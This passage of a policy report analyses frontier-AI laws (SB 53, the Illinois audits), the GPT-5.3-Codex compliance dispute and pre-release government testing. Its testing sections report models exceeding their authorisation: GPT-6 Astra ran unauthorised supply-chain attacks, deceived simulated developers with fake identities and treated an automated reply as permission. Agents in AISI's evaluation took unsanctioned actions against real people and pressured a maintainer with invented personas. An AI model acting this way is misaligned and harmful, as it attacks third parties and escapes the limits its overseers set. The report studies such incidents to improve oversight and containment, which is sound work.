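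New York kept one difference that could matter a great deal for learning. According to Mondaq, its new office can issue regulations, including rules on what developers must publish after an incident. Officials there could correct a badly designed duty themselves, while California and Illinois would generally need new legislation.

Federal pressure also affects which differences exist between state AI laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws from 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 from 39 states at the same point in 2025. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", but exempted some subjects, including child safety. State laws then shifted towards child safety. Brennen found that the states that had stopped legislating followed no simple pattern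 by party or by the federal broadband money at stake. Still, the laws that exist are partly the ones that legislators expected to survive a federal challenge, so they may be milder than what states would otherwise have tried.

### What makes a comparison informative

Lawmakers can learn something from a comparison if they name the outcome in advance, measure it under a baseline, and change one provision at a time.

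Naming the outcome in advance prevents people on every side from later choosing whichever figure suits them. The outcome also has to happen often enough to measure. There have been no catastrophes, so researchers can't compare two laws by the number under each. They have to use something more common that plausibly leads to catastrophe, such as broken safety promises or the time a developer takes to notice that something has gone wrong, which was long in the Hugging Face case.

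A baseline is the same measurement taken before the new provision took effect or in a place that doesn't have it. Without one, a state that counts ten broken promises in a year cannot tell whether its law is failing or has reduced the number from thirty.

Changing one provision at a time is harder, because legislatures pass provisions in packages. Illinois's Act differs from California's in its audits, but also in its registration fees, its larger penalties for repeat violations and its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reports. If developers behaved better after 2028, any of these differences could be the reason. New York is a closer match for Illinois because it has the same deadline and penalties and also makes large developers register, but California has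 the longer record.

Even a careful comparison will include very few companies. Suppose eight developers fall under these laws. If a new rule had no effect, each developer's record would be about as likely to improve as to worsen, and at least seven of the eight would still move in the same direction about 7 per cent of the time. With five developers, all five would move in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time. Researchers can get more data by counting individual promises or model releases, but these are not independent, because a company's habits affect all of its promises and releases.

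### The same companies under every law

The biggest obstacle is that these few companies fall under every law at once and may follow the strictest one everywhere. The International Center for Law & Economics describes the general pattern using the example of eggs. California forbids the sale of eggs from hens kept in too little space, even if the eggs come from other states. The Center argues that producers must either adopt California's standard for all their business or lose the largest state market, and it objects to this as national regulation without national consent. The effect on learning is just as serious, because if every producer adopts California's standard, nobody can find out how hens fare under laxer laws in other states.

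AI developers have more reason than egg producers to behave the same way everywhere. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school points out that training a model takes months and that a company can't train a separate one for each state. He concludes that some state AI laws may unconstitutionally regulate conduct elsewhere, and suggests that companies supervised through sandboxes would be better laboratories than states. He concedes that the constitutional basis for this limit is unsettled. Whether or not courts accept the limit, any rule that changes how a company trains a model changes the model for everyone, including people in states that rejected the rule.

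Published documents spread in the same way. A safety framework that a developer posts online for California is available in Illinois and in Brussels. The memo *AI Audits* discusses a single "superset" compliance programme for the EU and several American states, built around the report that developers prepare for the EU's code of practice. That would save companies money, but researchers couldn't credit a good result to any one of the laws. The EU's penalties make it even harder to isolate a state law's effect. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU and $1 million for a first violation in Illinois, so if it behaves well in both places, the EU's law is the more likely cause.

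The states should therefore vary the rules that a company can't apply nationwide, which are mostly rules about the government's own conduct. California's incident reports go to its emergency services office, New York's to an office inside its financial regulator, and Illinois's to its emergency management agency and attorney general. If one serious incident leads a developer to report to all of them, researchers can compare how soon each office asked questions and whether it warned anyone. The overlap between the laws helps here, because the offices would be responding to the same company and incident with nearly the same information.

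Lawmakers should also keep some protections out of these trials. Nobody should run a comparison in which one group of developers drops its filters against biological weapons, since one bad result could do permanent harm. A safer design sets the same minimum everywhere and lets jurisdictions differ only in what they add to it. The drawback is that nobody would learn whether the minimum itself was necessary.

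### A worked example: mandatory audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. Suppose California wants to know whether to do the same.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits test companies against their own standards. They can catch a developer that breaks its promises,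 but one that promised very little could pass easily.

It is better to compare developers over time than to compare Illinois with California, because the developers in both states are the same. Large developers have had to publish frameworks under SB 53 since January 2026, so 2026 and 2027 can serve as the baseline and 2028 and 2029 as the trial. Illinois's framework and audit requirements begin on the same day, which would normally make their effects impossible to separate. But these companies already have frameworks because of California, so the audit is most of what changes for them.

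Developers might also improve for other reasons, such as embarrassment over the Hugging Face attack. A standard way to allow for that is to compare the audited duties with duties that the audit doesn't directly cover, like the protections for whistleblowers. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers met 80 per cent of the audited duties before 2028 and 90 per cent afterwards, while their record on the other duties rose from 80 to 86 per cent. Six of the ten points would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the audits is four points. If the auditors' presence made companies more careful about everything, the true effect would be larger.

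Researchers would need to start collecting these measures before the audits begin:

1. The share of checkable promises that each developer kept. They would list every promise in its framework that is specific enough to test, then look for evidence at each model release.
2. The number of such promises. Lawyers who know that an auditor is coming may rewrite a framework in vaguer words.
3. The time between a failure and the moment when someone with authority to stop it finds out.
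4. What developers already spend on outside checks, in fees, staff time and delayed releases.

Once the audits start, researchers would also measure the number of deviations that auditors find and the share that developers fix before the next audit. They should expect the number of known failures to rise at first, because good auditors find problems that were already there. A simple count of failures would make good audits look harmful, so the measures have to separate how many problems exist from how many have been found.

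The researchers should publish their criteria before the first audit. For instance, they could count the result in favour of audits if auditors found undisclosed material deviations at two or more developers, the developers fixed at least three-quarters of them by the next audit, and the frameworks still contained as many testable promises as before. They could count it against audits if the number of testable promises fell by a fifth, or if a later incident exposed a serious deviation in a period that an auditor had approved. Two rounds of expensive audits that found nothing new would also count against them, but only if someone had checked the auditors' work.

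That last condition is the weak point in the Illinois design. A clean report could mean that the developer complied or that the auditor missed something. A second team could find out which by repeating a sample of the audits, but the Act doesn't provide for this. It entitles even state officials only to a report with the developer's redactions, so a repeat audit would need the developer's consent or an amendment to the Act.

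Audits done for other reasons could also spoil the baseline. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discusses a voluntary agreement between the White House and some leading AI companies, in which the companies promise, among other things, to have an external auditor. In September 2026, California's governor also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on independent checks of AI and the people who perform them. If developers hire auditors in 2027 for any of these reasons, little will change in 2028 and the Illinois audits will look pointless. Researchers could then compare the published reports to study whether legally required audits find more than voluntary ones, provided they had recorded which developers already had an auditor and what that auditor was allowed to see.

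The Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028, and the state's first yearly review is due on 1 January 2029. Nobody will know whether developers fixed what the auditors found until the second round, later in 2029. California could get some answers sooner by asking a few developers to volunteer for a practice audit in 2027. It couldn't treat the results as typical, but it would learn what an audit costs and whether auditors can find anything in the time they are given.

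## Testing transparency duties

The Illinois audits can only be as good as the safety frameworks they rely on. California's first year of mandatory frameworks provides some evidence of whether an outsider can hold a company to its framework.

### What SB 53 makes a developer disclose

The duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires three documents:

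1. A safety framework. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a plan that covers ten topics. They include how it defines and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer must review the plan every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
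2. A transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the document that many already publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.
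3. A summary for the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

Developers publish the transparency report only when they release a model. For an unreleased model, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, California has to rely on the framework and the confidential summaries.

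Before 2026, a safety framework was a voluntary promise. A large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, but it still decides what the framework contains. The law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply with a weak plan.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, but this exemption doesn't excuse a developer that fails to follow its framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

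### Why California began with disclosure

The reasoning comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. That bill would have created new liability for harms and required developers to be able to shut their models down (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The report takes no position on any bill, but the legislature cited it in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025).

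Bommasani and colleagues start from the possibility of severe and sometimes irreversible harm from powerful AI, though experts disagree about how likely it is. They argue that lawmakers shouldn't wait for harm to occur, because they can also learn from simulations, tests and the history of other technologies. But the evidence on AI is poor. The science of evaluating models is immature, and the industry has no settled norms about what to disclose. They conclude that early rules should generate evidence through disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and reports of harm. They also draw on the regulation of consumer products and energy to argue that companies' claims need independent checks.

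The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes SB 53 in the same terms, as trusting the companies' expertise and then verifying. Ziosi and the co-authors hope that California's experience will give Congress evidence for a federal law.

Both reports give reasons to doubt that a rule tried now can easily be fixed later. Bommasani and colleagues point to the early internet, where first choices shaped what followed, and the Carnegie writers expect California's first decisions about SB 53 to affect how it manages risk for years. Companies build compliance teams around a format, and other states copy it, as New York and Illinois have. This makes the rule harder to change and so limits its use as a trial.

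SB 53 also does much more to build trust in developers than to verify what they say. Lawmakers left SB 1047's provisions on outside audits out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 requires a developer to disclose whether outsiders assessed its model, but the developer can answer that none did.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

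Early in 2026, after the law took effect, the Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official reporting system, so developers had to use contact details on its website. In February Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law.

The first public dispute over compliance came that same month, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework forbids releasing a High model without safeguards against the risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI listed several safeguards, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

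These were mainly safeguards against hackers who might misuse the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without a different set of safeguards, against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed these only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have such autonomy. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card.

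This case is a good test of whether an outsider can tell if a developer followed its framework. OpenAI broke its framework only if the misalignment safeguards were missing and either the High rating alone required them or the model also had long-range autonomy. The table covers each condition in turn.

| Question | What the public could see | Could an outsider settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI rate the model High in cybersecurity? | The system card | Yes |
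| Did that rating alone require misalignment safeguards? | The framework, and OpenAI's later explanation of it | No, because the two sides read the text differently |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI's verdict, which rested on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement | No, because OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this |
| Were the safeguards missing? | No sign of them, according to the Midas Project | Not without records from inside the company |

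An outsider could therefore answer one question in four. The Midas Project had a reasonable argument on autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. But neither point establishes what safeguards OpenAI had in place. The most damaging fact for OpenAI is its own concession that the framework was ambiguous, because it wrote the text and could have clarified it before the release. If the text really was ambiguous, nobody outside could have known what the company had promised.

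OpenAI also treated uncertainty in opposite ways. It applied safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but went without the extra safeguards for autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated the ability. Either approach might be defensible, but if a framework doesn't specify which one applies, the developer can choose after seeing the results. Readers need to know what happens when a test is inconclusive, because that may be the usual result with new models.

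Another problem is that an explanation in a system card can change what a framework requires in practice without triggering the duty to publish changes. If OpenAI had materially changed the framework itself, it would have had to publish the new version with a justification. California could close this gap by requiring developers to publish interpretations in the same way as amendments.

The California Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could have settled more of this than any outsider. Internal messages would show how OpenAI's staff understood the framework before the release, and engineering records would show which safeguards were running. But the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. The Midas Project couldn't go to court instead. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence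 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over a developer's failure to comply.

Prosecutors have good reasons to stay silent about investigations, but their silence keeps others from learning much of what they could from a test case. Other developers didn't learn whether an ambiguous framework protects them. If the office decided not to bring a case, it could publish a short explanation of how it reads the law without revealing anything confidential.

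### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Misalignment safeguards came up again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported after the Hugging Face attack that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put them in place for large-scale internal use. It isn't known whether an answer in February would have prevented the attack, but it would have forced OpenAI to clarify which safeguards it was committed to.

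California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, among others, so the case could in principle still include a breach of SB 53.

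Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public with assurances that it tested its models under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it responded to his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself, that they aren't confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major lab has found,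 and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports.

Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than companies usually do about security failures, but it may have told the state little about its other incidents.

The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be at most $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. A court might count violations differently, and the state is also seeking injunctions and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost OpenAI much more.

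People who want fewer AI rules could reasonably ask what SB 53 adds if the state can sue under ordinary business law. Its disclosure duties are meant to warn officials of a problem before it harms anyone, whereas Bonta sued only after an attack that Hugging Face had discovered and made public. There is no public evidence that the duties gave officials that warning in this case. The confidential summaries are the part of SB 53 best suited to providing it, since they cover internal use, but a developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made. In June, OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood the warning signs from May, so the company could have sent California an honest summary that left out the danger.

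### Reports for the public or for the regulator

In the EU, most of the information developers disclose goes to officials. A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and present the supporting evidence, including any reports from outside evaluators. The developer can redact only what national security law requires it to withhold. It publishes a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

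If OpenAI had explained its judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex in a report of this kind, officials could have read its reasoning on autonomy and asked for more. The Midas Project would probably have had less information to work from. The European approach therefore suits questions that depend on secret evidence. Public documents suit questions about what a company promised, because many people can read them and some will be more suspicious than a regulator. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Office reads the reports carefully, and California's confidential summaries have the same weakness.

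Governments could compare the two approaches directly, because the same developers release the same models in both places. A few researchers with permission to read the confidential documents could list every claim in one model's European report that its California report leaves out. If the omissions were mostly trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, California's redaction rules would seem about right. If they were mostly unfavourable test results, the public would be misled.

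### Who checks the claims

Under California's rules, developers make the first decision about what to redact. They must keep the full text for five years, but the law's disclosure section gives nobody else a right to read it. The Attorney General can subpoena the text, but that takes time and grounds for suspicion. Redactions matter most when they hide the evidence behind a conclusion, as happened when Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative about the pace of the company's AI research.

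California has begun to regulate the auditors who might do the checking, through SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AI auditors will have to register with the state from January 2029. Governor Newsom has since ordered agencies to meet some of the two laws' deadlines about a year sooner. An auditor can't review its own earlier work or have a financial interest likely to affect its judgement. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but hiring one may reduce its legal liability.

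Even a registered auditor usually works under contract to the company it assesses. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has called this a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). There are also few independent experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic, and another Carnegie writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The state also gains from such moves, but a regulator that depends on so few people will struggle to find reviewers with no ties to the industry.

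Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November a group of experts advised Newsom that the state should set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's development. This would replace SB 53's central idea, that companies write their own plans. The recommendation came before the first yearly review of the law, due in January 2027. It may be a sensible response to the attacks of 2026, but it was based on those incidents, not on any measurement of how developers had followed their frameworks. If California adopted it during 2027, researchers would lose part of the baseline they need to judge the Illinois audits.

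State standards would solve the problem of weak plans and let people compare developers, which is difficult while each company defines its own thresholds. But they would be harder to keep current. A middle course would let companies choose their own safeguards but require each promise to state what triggers it, what the developer will then do, what happens if the tests are inconclusive, and what record will prove that the developer acted.

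### Signs that the duties are failing

The number of complaints is a poor measure of whether disclosure works. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because the Preparedness Framework tied particular safeguards to a particular rating. If OpenAI had only promised to take "appropriate measures", there would have been nothing to complain about. A year without complaints might mean that companies were keeping their promises, or that they had stopped making promises others could check.

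Better warning signs are available from the documents themselves:

- A statement that no observation could show to be false. "We assess risk thoroughly" is one, while "we will not release a High model without these safeguards" can be checked at least in part.
- Test results with no figure that would have changed the decision, as in the biology tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.
- A company that explains what its framework means only when a release has made the question awkward.
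- Officials who learn of serious problems from victims or the press, when the developer had already sent them a summary for the same period.

The last sign is the most serious, because it would mean that the information existed and that the state's main source of it had failed. Only the Office of Emergency Services can check for it, by comparing the summaries it received before July 2026 with what investigators later found at OpenAI. The comparison would take very little work, and the office could publish the result without publishing the summaries.

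## Testing models before release

When a law only requires disclosure, officials learn about the assessments a developer chose to make. Outside testers with access to a model before its release can look for problems the developer missed or played down. How much this protects the public depends on who can request a test, what access testers get, how long they have, who sees the results and whether a bad result can delay the release.

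### How governments test models now

Britain has the most developed arrangement, and it is voluntary. AISI works under agreements between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. AISI said in 2024 that it concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best available.

Developers give AISI more access than customers get. They let it switch off their cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking, so that testers can see what the model could do without these filters. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the two organizations met about once a week, according to an OpenAI statement in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

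AISI shared its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra with the British Prime Minister before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. Network operators who relied on AISI for a warning did not get one until OpenAI had been selling the model for about two weeks.

In the United States, the government's testing centre, CAISI, has tested OpenAI's products on similar terms. In 2025 it found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on the web for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites, and a trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing works well for problems like these because the developer wants to fix them and can do so without holding back a product.

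CAISI has since become weaker. According to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story published by N+, the centre has $10 million a year, no permanent director and no recent public research. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring more money. The government has also renamed the centre CAISSI, adding "Super Intelligence" to its full name.

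A newer US arrangement covers only hacking ability. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may submit models for review. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), if a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with any other outside partner. The government helps choose those partners, but the order sets no criteria for the choice. The order also rules out mandatory licensing.

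The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake, and recommends that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models.

The 30 days are a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying new models, according to a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Companies can accept a review more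 easily if it fits around the launch date, but a short review leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is longer than 30 days but within 90. The comparison is rough because METR was answering a broader question than the NSA's.

Outsiders cannot tell how the framework is working. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents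 to a non-profit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That risk doesn't apply to publishing how many models were tested or whether a result has ever changed a release. Without those facts, other governments can learn almost nothing from the main federal trial of pre-release testing.

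A government can also test a model without anyone's permission once it is on sale. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT by posing as people planning attacks. All four products resisted to some extent, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that the investigators had run too few trials to compare the products. Covert tests are a useful check on developers' claims about their safeguards, but these results came out in November, months after the tests, and concerned products already in use.

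### What testers found in GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would attack targets that its instructions had not authorised. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also used fake identities to deceive simulated developers.

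AISI ran the tests in a simulation, so no real system was at risk, and it had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. It then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

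AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It also notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. The 29.2 per cent is therefore better treated as evidence that, without its filters, the newer model was more than four times as likely as Sol to go beyond its instructions in this setting. It is not an estimate of what customers should expect.

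OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described Astra as better aligned than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Both results can be true, because a model could improve on average and still get worse in the situations that matter most. OpenAI looked at a very large number of tasks, most of which probably offered little reason to break the rules, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to examine a known kind of failure.

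AISI's approach has a weakness too. As it acknowledged, tests built on past incidents don't reveal failures that no earlier model has shown.

OpenAI knew about AISI's finding when it released the model on 3 September. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* discussed the finding the next day. On 9 September OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI published its own account on 28 September.

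In this case voluntary testing found the problem in time, and releasing the model may have been reasonable given the safeguards. But no law sets a maximum rate of unauthorised attacks, and OpenAI could decide on its own to release the model, without AISI's agreement.

### When the tests attacked real targets

In 2026, testing itself caused harm. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's evaluations. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own cyber evaluations. Help Net Security attributes this to a set-up mistake that left a third-party testing environment connected to the internet. In August, a private cybersecurity tester reported a similar problem, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

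AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) details an incident in AISI's own testing. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents went outside the test and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

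This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), 1 of the 35 with Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

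Unlike the agents at OpenAI, these agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agents to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

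The agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July and may have gone undetected for up to three days. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. AISI discovered the incident only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the 28th, and contained it within about an hour.

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. This is the pacing problem on a small scale. Testing procedures can go out of date just as laws can, and AISI's did even though it could change the procedure at any time.

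### Containment duties for testers

The incidents suggest some duties that a government could impose on anyone who tests a frontier model, including its own institutes:

1. Keep tests off the internet unless someone has justified the access in writing, and then allow only the sites the test needs.
2. Watch the test live, with a system or a person able to stop it at once.
3. Check beforehand that the task has a legitimate solution, and tell the agents plainly what they may not do.
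4. Strengthen the containment whenever the developer's filters are off. In July, AISI removed the filters while leaving the internet connection open.

AISI has adopted much of this. It now requires a justification for internet access and checks its tasks more carefully, and it is adding live monitoring. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published ten practices that overlap with the list, including strict lists of permitted connections and a risk assessment before a test begins. The practices are voluntary, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies advise designing controls on the assumption that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes.

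Testers will go on making mistakes, so containment needs at least one barrier that still holds after a mistake. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that even AISI's Zero Energy range had a configuration mistake, but it did no harm outside the simulation because AISI had turned the internet off.

The objection to these duties is that they make tests less realistic. Real attackers have the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. In the GPT-6 Astra test, AISI avoided much of this problem by also simulating the outside world. A model may recognise the simulation, which could make the result misleading, but a misleading result does less damage than an attack on a stranger.

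Another gap is that the state laws on frontier AI put their safety duties mainly on developers, so an outside evaluator that runs a developer's model without proper containment may not be breaking any of them. The simplest fix is to make the developer responsible for checking the containment before it hands over a model with the filters off. If the evaluator is a government institute, someone outside the institute would have to check. AISI has asked METR to review the July incident, which is a start, but that review would come after the fact.

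### What drug approval depends on

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what it would take to license frontier models as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. They define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the company may go ahead.

Testing and approval requirements strengthen each other. A regulator can insist on proper testing because companies need the results to get approval. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator likely has a higher standard than they do. A company that expects to seek approval again has a reason to behave well now. This incentive would probably be strong for frontier developers, which release models every few months.

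Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that made this workable for medicines, several of which frontier AI does not meet:

| What approval requires | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can define | A particular molecule | Developers and users can change a model after approval, by training it further or giving it new tools |
| Companies the regulator can identify | A sponsor applies for each drug | The main developers are well known, but falling costs could add many more |
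| Tests that measure the risk | Long experience of harms such as liver damage | Testers often can't assign probabilities, and mostly look for harms that people have already imagined |
| Sight of the tests | Companies register every drug they study | Developers share information unevenly and may not record all their tests |
| Control over unapproved products | Insurers, doctors and drug enforcement agencies make them hard to sell | Companies could develop models unannounced or abroad, though large training runs need computing power that outsiders may be able to detect |

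The problem in the third row is the most serious. If a drug damages the liver in a trial, the regulator can draw on decades of experience to judge the risk to patients. Nobody can yet convert a 29.2 per cent attack rate, measured in a simulation without filters, into a risk to the public. Carpenter and Ezell compare such testing with the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

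A check just before release can also come too late. An unapproved drug does little harm on a shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some development work should need approval too, and the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model, makes their question more pressing.

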